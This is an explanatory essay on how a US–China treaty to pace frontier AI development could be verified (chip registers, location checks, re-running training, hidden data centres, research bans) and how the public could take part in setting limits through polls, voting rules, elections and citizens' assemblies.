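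Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which creates another difficulty. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities. Beijing tolerates that arrangement but might object to one that gave Taiwan a central role in a much more important treaty.

China has rejected some efforts to limit nuclear weapons and joined others. In 2020 it refused to join arms-control talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal was much smaller, and in 2024 it suspended talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. But it signed the test ban in 1996 after 45 nuclear tests, even though the United States had carried out more than 1,000. It seems more willing to accept a rule that stops everyone than one based on what each side already has. That favours a ban on large training runs over a treaty that fixes each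 country's share of the world's chips.

American participation is at least as doubtful. Naharnet reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The United States would also be giving up a lead, and a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Beijing has little reason to make concessions for an agreement that Washington isn't offering, so China's silence on training limits is weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious American proposal.

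## Could anyone check that a limit was being kept?

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to keep a limit on AI, so verification is central to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for and what researchers are working on. They could start checking large, declared data centres within about a year if governments let them in. Small hidden sites are much harder to find, and better training methods will make them more dangerous.

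*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods and estimates how long each would take to prepare. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government would be willing to spend billions of dollars on breaking the rules, but they think countries could probably still verify many kinds of agreement at short notice. Most of the methods need years of development, but giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology.

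| Method | What it can show | Time to prepare | How intrusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Declared chips are where their owner says | Under a year | Very: foreign inspectors enter data centres |
| Timed signals from chips | Roughly where a connected chip is | 2–4 years | Slightly |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Under a year | Slightly |
| Re-running parts of a training run | The run happened as the developer recorded it | 1–5 years | Very, unless both sides trust the computers that do it |
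| Limits on connections between chips | A group of chips isn't part of a larger training run | Under a year | Moderately: cameras and network checks, but no access to code |
| Secure devices on or beside chips | What a chip is doing | 2–5 years | Slightly, once installed |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Under a year | Moderately: inspectors question staff |

These estimates date from late 2024, so the waits should be shorter by now for any method that people have seriously worked on.

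### Finding the chips

The low-tech approach is a register in which owners declare every AI chip. Inspectors visit and check a random sample of serial numbers, and cameras monitor whether anyone moves chips between visits. A good precedent is a 1987 missile treaty, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

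New chips are fairly easy to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI traced to an owner. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even a register that was 99.9 per cent complete would miss about 20,000 chips.

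Smugglers can also fool inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men set out dummy servers with copied serial numbers to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to test whether equipment works, in addition to reading its labels.

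Another approach is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the connection may be bad.

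Avellar and Grunewald think this method could be ready for export controls in about a year, with a server network costing at most $12.5 million a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate it will take longer because they assume a government will try to extract the chip's secret key, which would let another machine answer in its place. The method also can't locate a chip in a warehouse.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirement "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they didn't put it in writing.

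### Could a country hide a data centre?

A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and has to get rid of the heat. The table shows how quickly this changes with size. Sizes are in H100 equivalents, the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips, and the times assume the same useful speed per chip as in the earlier examples. The treaty draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

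| Size of hidden cluster | What might give it away | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power use of a small city | 7 hours | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers beside a small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Very little, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 9 months | 400 years |

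Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that, detection becomes much harder. Their figure relies heavily on one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they would also find it harder to detect a site that a government was hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of even 100,000 H100 equivalents.

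Electricity records are of limited help. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a cluster of 100 chips. Inspectors would also need the local power company to share its records, which a cheating government could prevent.

The threat from hidden chips therefore depends heavily on how high the limit is set. They are a modest threat to a limit near today's frontier, which a country would need years or a huge site to break, but a serious threat to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which someone could break with a single container of chips in less than a year.

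### What are the chips doing?

Training a model and answering a user's question use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors can't easily tell them apart from outside. Inspectors could read the code, but companies and governments guard their code and model parameters closely. Most other methods of checking are designed to reveal less.

One option is to re-run part of the work:

1. The developer records the whole training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals.
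2. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
3. A data centre that both sides trust repeats the training from one saved copy to the next and checks that the results match.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 intervals in the record are false. An inspector who re-runs 60 intervals has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If only ten are false, the chance drops to 46 per cent.

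The two sides would first have to build a data centre that neither could use to spy on the other. Re-running also confirms only the work that the developer declared. To rule out other work, inspectors have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. If they can account for 95 per cent of the time at a site with 10,000 chips, the rest equals 500 chips running constantly. Those could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, though they would take 16 years to reach 10²⁶. Scher and Thiergart add that developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may actually use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could hide forbidden work in the difference.

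Limiting the connections between chips avoids some of these problems. During large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters, but when a model answers questions, the chips running it send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 well-connected chips and restrict the data that passes between groups. People could keep using existing language models, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large one together.

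Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best choices if countries need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment. They warn that it might hinder permitted work on images and video, and that researchers are getting better at training across slow connections. If the limit were very low, inspectors would also need smaller groups or additional checks, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven months.

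The more ambitious solution is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record the chip's work or block forbidden tasks, and an international body could update its rules remotely. Developing the processor might take one to two years, and producing it and fitting it to existing chips might take another year. Each country would also have to be sure that the other hadn't built in a secret weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools a treaty most needs, such as meters and off-switches built into chips, are still in development.

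Engineers are now testing parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using equipment outside the chips to record all the traffic in and out of a cluster, which inspectors could then compare with the developer's records. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes its own pilot system for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds this kind of hardware, so its optimism deserves some caution. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team attacking its methods and publishing both failures and successes, which is the kind of public testing the field needs.

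### Checking what researchers work on

Research leaves fewer physical traces than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100 equivalents to develop. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster that owners would have to declare under the draft treaty, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

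Inspectors would have two advantages. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, so their employers and governments know who many of them are. And many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. If inspectors reviewed all training on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods, a secret project couldn't easily use those clusters to test or apply its discoveries.

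Scher lists 28 methods of checking compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most useful against secret projects. Both are ready now. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, plus asylum for informants and their families. International inspectors could also interview researchers, though a researcher may lie to protect relatives at home.

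Scher favours automated review for companies that declare their work. An AI system would scan code and experiment records for forbidden research and report only what it found, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that the AI system reported truthfully and was hard to trick. Resident auditors are a simpler alternative. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Some other methods, such as monitoring researchers' work devices, would risk enabling political surveillance.

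Banning the research would probably discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Discouraging people matters less if AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no researchers who might inform on it. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban.

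### Why a compute limit goes stale

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as better methods let developers achieve more with the same compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained at the limit after two years would perform as well as one trained with eight times as much compute when the limit was set. The estimate is very uncertain, and their range of five to 14 months gives factors from 28 down to about three.

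The data behind the eight-month estimate end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research, so the compute needed to reach a given capability probably halves faster than that in 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed also suggests this. If the halving time has fallen to four months, a fixed compute limit would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed 64 times as much compute at the start. Four months is a rough guess based on one company, but it is a better basis for policy than assuming that nothing has changed.

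Regulators would have to cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.25 × 10²³ within two years to keep up with even the eight-month halving rate. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference that equals less than seven years of progress at this rate.

Hidden sites also become more useful over time. If training a model takes a cluster of 80,000 H100s today, training an equally capable model would take 10,000 in two years and 1,250 in four. The cluster would go from conspicuous to very hard to find, and newer chips would make it even harder to find by using less electricity for the same work. Restricting research could slow this down, but research restrictions are the hardest kind to check.

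Another weakness of compute limits is that models can gain new abilities by spending longer on a problem, without any new training (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large training run is visible and produces evidence before the model is finished. But negotiators would need to agree in advance on how to replace this measure.

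### Is it easier in one country?

A government can check a few companies on its own territory far more easily than it can check a rival country. It can demand their records, search their offices and compare their accounts with those of their chip and electricity suppliers. Employees can report violations without fleeing abroad. The companies have no army to protect a secret site, and the checks don't require inventing a chip that two hostile powers both trust.

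For example, an American inspector could check that Anthropic had postponed its pretraining run by comparing its computing bills with its activity logs and then interviewing a few engineers. Embedded evaluators could already do much of this if they had full access. A secret run at the frontier would need tens of thousands of chips, and everyone who worked on it would have to keep quiet. That silence seems unlikely at a company where hundreds of employees signed a public call for pacing.

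Restrictions on research would still be difficult to check, because inspectors would have to judge what each experiment was for. Regulators also need enough staff. The US agency that enforces chip export controls has broad legal powers, but Avellar and Grunewald report that a small budget and outdated technology hold it back. They suggest having accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

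### How much certainty is enough?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. As Daley recounts, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests.

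Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year, one of them is a nuclear test, and inspectors choose which to investigate at random. Three inspections a year have a 15 per cent chance of catching the test, and seven have a 35 per cent chance. A country that cheated once a year for five years would have a 44 per cent chance of never being caught with three inspections a year, and a 12 per cent chance with seven. Calculating these odds doesn't settle which risk a government should accept.

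Other treaties have settled for very different levels of certainty:

- **Biological weapons:** The 1972 convention has no standing inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining.
- **Chemical weapons:** Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Nobody has ever used this power.
- **Nuclear material:** The International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. It now uses a much wider range of information about each country.

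An AI treaty that relied on inspecting declared data centres could miss undeclared ones, repeating the mistake made in Iraq. But with wider access, inspectors may learn how quickly a country can assemble chips or which sites its military uses. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about cheating, and opponents of the treaty use those doubts to demand even more access. Better AI could make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

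NIPP, an American defence think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control, arguing that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. That is a strong objection to treating every AI model like a weapon, but a weaker one to limiting large training runs, because inspectors can count chips without having to measure a model's intelligence.

How certain countries must be of catching violations depends on what one undetected violation could do. If they have agreed only to slow down near the frontier, a country that hides 10,000 chips gains little, and a fair chance of getting caught may be enough to deter it. If they have banned superintelligence because a single system could kill everyone, the same hidden cluster may be intolerable, especially once AI methods improve. Deterrence also works badly on a government that expects to gain a permanent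 victory before anyone can punish it.

Detecting violations quickly matters as much as detecting them with certainty. Ten thousand chips can pass the draft treaty's limit in three days, so inspectors who came once a year would discover the violation long after someone had copied the finished model. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with consequences agreed in advance. Daley's test case is an agreement more modest than a cap on AI capabilities. The United States and China would have to declare every training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring, and undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be forbidden. This would give both sides some warning without requiring either to stop.

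Governments could begin testing verification methods before they agree on any limit. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI negotiators don't have that long, and Daley proposes short rounds of joint tests instead. Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into specific claims that each could check, and develop the tools in a way that both would trust.

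## How could the public take part in the decision?

Someone has to choose a limit before inspectors can check whether companies are keeping to it. So far executives and officials have made the choices that affect the pace of AI, and no country has put the question to a popular vote. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. It is much less clear what a public vote would decide, because the result would depend on who voted, what the options were and how many votes a proposal needed.

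### Who should have a say?

Many democratic theorists start from the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Americans can vote for the governments that could stop him. An American company that built superintelligence would put the rest of the world in much the same position.

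In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision is circular. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect before knowing what the decision is, and that depends on who takes part in making it. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. In practice, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on nearly every decision.

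The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was very likely the best one available, but he recognized that it could extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections. For most decisions, this implication is a good reason to doubt Goodin's version. The objection is weaker for superintelligence, which could kill or cure people in every country.

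No existing institution could hold a global vote on AI fairly. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has one vote, the same as India, with 1.4 billion. If every person had an equal vote, Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes, although most frontier AI companies are American. Opinion also varies a lot between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans.

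Some theorists would give more votes to people who have more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss several ways to weight votes in *The All Affected Principle*. One is to weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. Another is to give everyone the same total voting power to spread across decisions as they like. Weighting by stakes would not work for the pace of AI, because a patient who might die during a delay and a child who might die in a catastrophe could each claim to have more at stake. Letting people spread their votes is more workable, but it would favour those who care about AI more than any other issue, including people who work for AI companies or own their shares.

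Later generations have the most at stake but can't vote. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can make recommendations to public bodies and require them to publish a response, but can't overrule them. Giving such a representative votes on AI would nearly decide the outcome in advance, because in Bostrom's calculations, counting future people justifies almost any delay that reduces the risk of extinction, while counting only people alive today often justifies a short one.

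Fung and Gray also mention ways to influence a decision without a vote, including the right to speak at a hearing and laws that require decision-makers to consider the people their choices affect. For instance, US law could require a regulator to take evidence from abroad before approving a large training run. This would give people much less influence than a vote, but governments could introduce it without creating a world electorate.

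### Should experts decide instead?

The usual case for delegating the decision is that most people haven't worked out what they want. *Democracy and representation* argues that people lack the information, analytical skill and imagination to have definite preferences about everything that affects them. Public views on AI illustrate the lack of information. In June 2026 only 12 per cent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, and 36 per cent thought China was ahead. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. A voter who wrongly believes China is ahead may badly misjudge what a slowdown would risk.

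Central banks are a common model for delegation. Legislators set the goal, such as low inflation, and officials choose the interest rate. For AI, legislators or voters could decide how much risk they would accept in return for faster progress, and scientists could estimate whether a given system exceeded that limit. This division of labour is sensible because an engineer may know better than a nurse whether the risk is 2 per cent or 10, but has no special authority on whether 2 per cent is worth taking.

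In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Americans' top three choices for who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth.

The choice of experts matters a great deal. In the same survey, people who did well on a quiz about what AI can do were more worried than others, and 79 per cent of them thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of people with low scores. But 52 per cent of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group listed. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a panel drawn from the industry would probably favour a faster pace than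 one drawn from informed outsiders.

### How the voting rule changes the answer

Suppose five groups of equal size want AI to advance at 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of today's speed, and each prefers whichever option is closer to the speed it wants. In a majority vote between any two speeds, 50 would beat every alternative. For example, the groups that want 0, 20 and 50 would choose it over 80, and the groups that want 50, 80 and 100 would choose it over 20.

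If every group must agree, the group that likes today's speed can block any change, and the speed stays at 100. Requiring four votes out of five gives a result in between. A slowdown then needs the support of the group that wants 80. That group will accept any reduced speed above 60, because such a speed is closer to 80 than 100 is.

The starting point also matters. Suppose the world had already halted AI development and the same five groups were voting on whether to restart it.

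| Votes needed | Starting from today's speed | Starting from a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | No lower than 60% | No higher than 40% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |

A demand for broad agreement favors whatever is already happening, which today is fast development. Under MIRI's draft treaty, it would favor a halt in development, because the United States and China would both have to agree to end it.

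In an example simpler than real politics, three groups disagree only about how to rank a compute limit, a ban on certain research and a rule on release. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the research ban, then the release rule, then the compute limit. The third prefers the release rule, then the compute limit, then the research ban. The compute limit beats the research ban, the research ban beats the release rule, and the release rule beats the compute limit, each by two votes to one. Majority voting therefore has no stable winner, and whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result.

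### The unilateralist's curse

At present each company decides for itself, which is dangerous even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which plenty of other people could have done but hadn't.

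If N developers consider a project that is in fact harmful, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one makes an error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 developers, it is 88 per cent. This problem is separate from the race between companies, which comes from bad incentives. Penalties for racing wouldn't solve it, because a developer who makes this mistake sincerely believes that going ahead will help.

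A single veto causes the opposite problem. Suppose each developer also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a safe and useful project.

| Who has to approve | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority approval does well on both counts. A very cautious person might prefer to require all five to approve, since delaying a good project for a few years is much less bad than allowing one catastrophic project.

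Real developers' mistakes aren't independent, because developers read the same research, hire from the same universities and use similar tests. If they all made exactly the same errors, the chance that someone would go ahead would be only 10 per cent, but a majority vote would also be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Their errors probably overlap only in part, which puts the chance below 41 per cent and makes voting a less reliable remedy for the curse.

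Developers could reduce the curse without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence, or that each become more cautious because others could also act. They calculate how cautious each should be when the typical error in estimating a project's value is as large as the typical variation in value between projects. Measured in units of that error, a lone developer would need only a positive estimate to go ahead, while each of two developers would need an estimate of at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1.

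*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. Its argument is reasonable for whistleblowers, who often act alone against their colleagues' judgment. But a superintelligence could do more harm than a leaked memo usually does, so there is a stronger case for requiring agreement before someone builds one.

A committee of developers could also replace five separate decisions with one, so none of this requires a public vote. The public is needed more to decide what counts as a good project.

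### What do people tell pollsters?

The most useful recent American polls come from organisations with different interests. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has a similar question. Other polls come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation and published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams covers a poll by the firm Data for Progress. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters to weigh regulation against Chinese competition.

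| Poll | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 (Labow) | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, about a quarter right |
| Pew, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | The same, plus "not sure" | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% right, 16% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Several positions on developing superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable |
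| Data for Progress, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Napolitan, 9–10 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether light regulation, or strict regulation that might let China lead, is the bigger risk | 43% light, 33% strict, 23% not sure |

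The finding that the public thinks AI is moving too fast is solid. Two good pollsters got almost the same figure seven months apart, and majorities in both parties held this view in the later poll. The figure also barely depended on which answers were offered. Pew Research Center (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer, and the people who chose it seem to have been mostly those who would otherwise have called the pace about right.

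Support for a ban is much less solid. Data for Progress found a 43-point lead for a pause and a ban, while the AI Policy Institute found a 45-point lead against a ban. The polls described somewhat different bans to different samples, but the gap is probably mainly because Data for Progress offered the policy or nothing, while the AI Policy Institute offered a ban or required standards. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a temporary ban and no rules, they preferred the ban by 63 per cent to 17. Asked separately, they also preferred standards to no regulation.

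Required standards, like 50 in the five-group example, could therefore beat either extreme in a one-on-one vote. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But required standards don't settle how fast AI is developed, because a standard can be easy or nearly impossible to meet.

The Data for Progress question also combined two policies, so someone who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban had no way to say so. The bill behind it is broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best current models arguably come close. Some of the 68 per cent may have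 thought the ban would cover only AI far beyond anything that exists.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people first read a description of superhuman AI, including many researchers' view that it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. Nearly three-quarters then supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The shares total well over 100 per cent, so more than a third of people must have supported both. These people may have agreed with any option that sounded careful.

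Mentioning China weakens support for regulation but doesn't reverse it. Even in the Napolitan poll, more people worried about too little regulation than too much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

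None of these results show how much people would give up for a slower pace. Answers can change a lot when the question states the trade-off. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. A poll on pacing should also state what delay would involve, for example by asking whether people would accept a two-year wait for new medicines in return for a given reduction in risk.

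### Can elections settle it?

Elections give the public power, but they are a clumsy way to decide how fast AI is developed, because people vote for candidates who also have views on taxes, abortion and wars. Voters also cannot choose between AI policies unless the parties offer different ones. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 per cent trusted neither.

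During the 2026 campaign, candidates of both parties were quicker than likely presidential contenders to endorse a pause on data centres, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the House in the same state, wanted to pause data centres and the development of AI models. Few races gave voters a clear choice about frontier AI itself.

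Elections are also far apart. At the rate METR most recently estimated, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold between the November 2026 midterms and the next presidential election. So voters can set a general direction, but someone else has to adjust the speed between elections.

### What did the data-centre votes decide?

The closest thing to a direct vote on AI came on 3 November 2026. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026).

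The evidence suggests that opposition to data centres comes more from local concerns than from a wish to slow AI. Capital B reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 61 per cent opposed new data centres in their own area, up 12 points since a survey in February and March (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable over the same months. If fear of AI had caused the change, we would expect those views to have worsened too.

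Messages about local costs also do better than calls to stop building data centres. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that data centres bring jobs and help America compete with China. A reply about protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share had a net score of +44, compared with +4 for one about slowing or stopping construction.

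By the all-affected principle, a town should decide about a data centre's noise, water and electricity use, since these mostly affect the neighbours. It is poorly placed to decide how fast AI should advance, because a company it turns away can build elsewhere, and only widespread refusals would slow training. State decisions could have more effect, and Annenberg notes that New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres.

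### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but surveys participants before and after the discussion instead of asking them for a joint proposal. Both are meant to show what the public would think if it had time to learn about an issue.

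The largest public consultations on AI have mostly been about how chatbots should behave. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups online, put questions to experts and filled in surveys before and after. Majorities thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers, and to act like humans, as long as users knew. The poll did not cover how fast Meta should develop AI. Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the results.

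In early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss how the EU should approach AI. The panel could only advise, and negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December.

British Columbia gave an assembly much more power, though on a different subject. In 2004 the province selected 160 citizens, mostly one man and one woman from each electoral district, to study its voting system for most of a year. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend a new one. The government had promised to put any such recommendation to a referendum, and 57.7 per cent of voters supported it in 2005, short of the 60 per cent the government had required.

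An assembly on the pace of AI could copy the advance promise. Without one, ministers or companies can accept the advice they like and shelve the rest. The assembly should also be fairly large. If 55 per cent of the public would favour a slowdown after hearing the evidence, a random group of 99 people would still have a majority against it about one time in six. With 1,000 people, that would happen about once in a thousand times. People who agree to spend several weekends on AI may also differ from those who decline, and a larger group wouldn't fix that.

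Because AI changes so much in a year, an assembly could do more good by setting lasting conditions than by choosing this year's compute limit. It could decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, which incidents should trigger a slowdown and who may end it. Officials could then apply those conditions quickly.

### What would "strong public buy-in" mean?

The October 2025 statement would prohibit superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in", among other conditions. The Center for AI Safety reports that Dean Ball and others criticised the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work, while the writer Scott Alexander defended such statements as a way to get people to work out the details. Establishing public buy-in would require deciding at least what to ask, who can vote and how much support is enough.

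A poll meant to measure public buy-in has to ask whether people support going ahead with development. If 68 per cent support a ban, buy-in is missing, but 40 per cent support for a ban wouldn't show that buy-in exists. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 16 per cent were content to develop superhuman AI quickly or through normal business, 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, and about 34 per cent would accept it once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe. If scientists ever confirmed that, and those people kept their word, support would rise to around half. Adding everyone whom the survey called ambiguous would bring it to about two-thirds. Scientific confirmation might therefore win public support, though perhaps only just enough to call it strong.

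By then voters should have a specific project to judge, with published estimates of the risk and of what would be lost by waiting, and the names of those who would control the system. Approval of superintelligence in the abstract would mean little, for the same reason as support for an abstract ban.

Deciding who should vote is harder. An American referendum would be feasible, at least with new legislation, but it would leave out most of the people at risk. A reasonable compromise would require a vote in each country that hosts a frontier developer and large deliberative polls elsewhere. Other countries would still have less say than they should under Goodin's principle.

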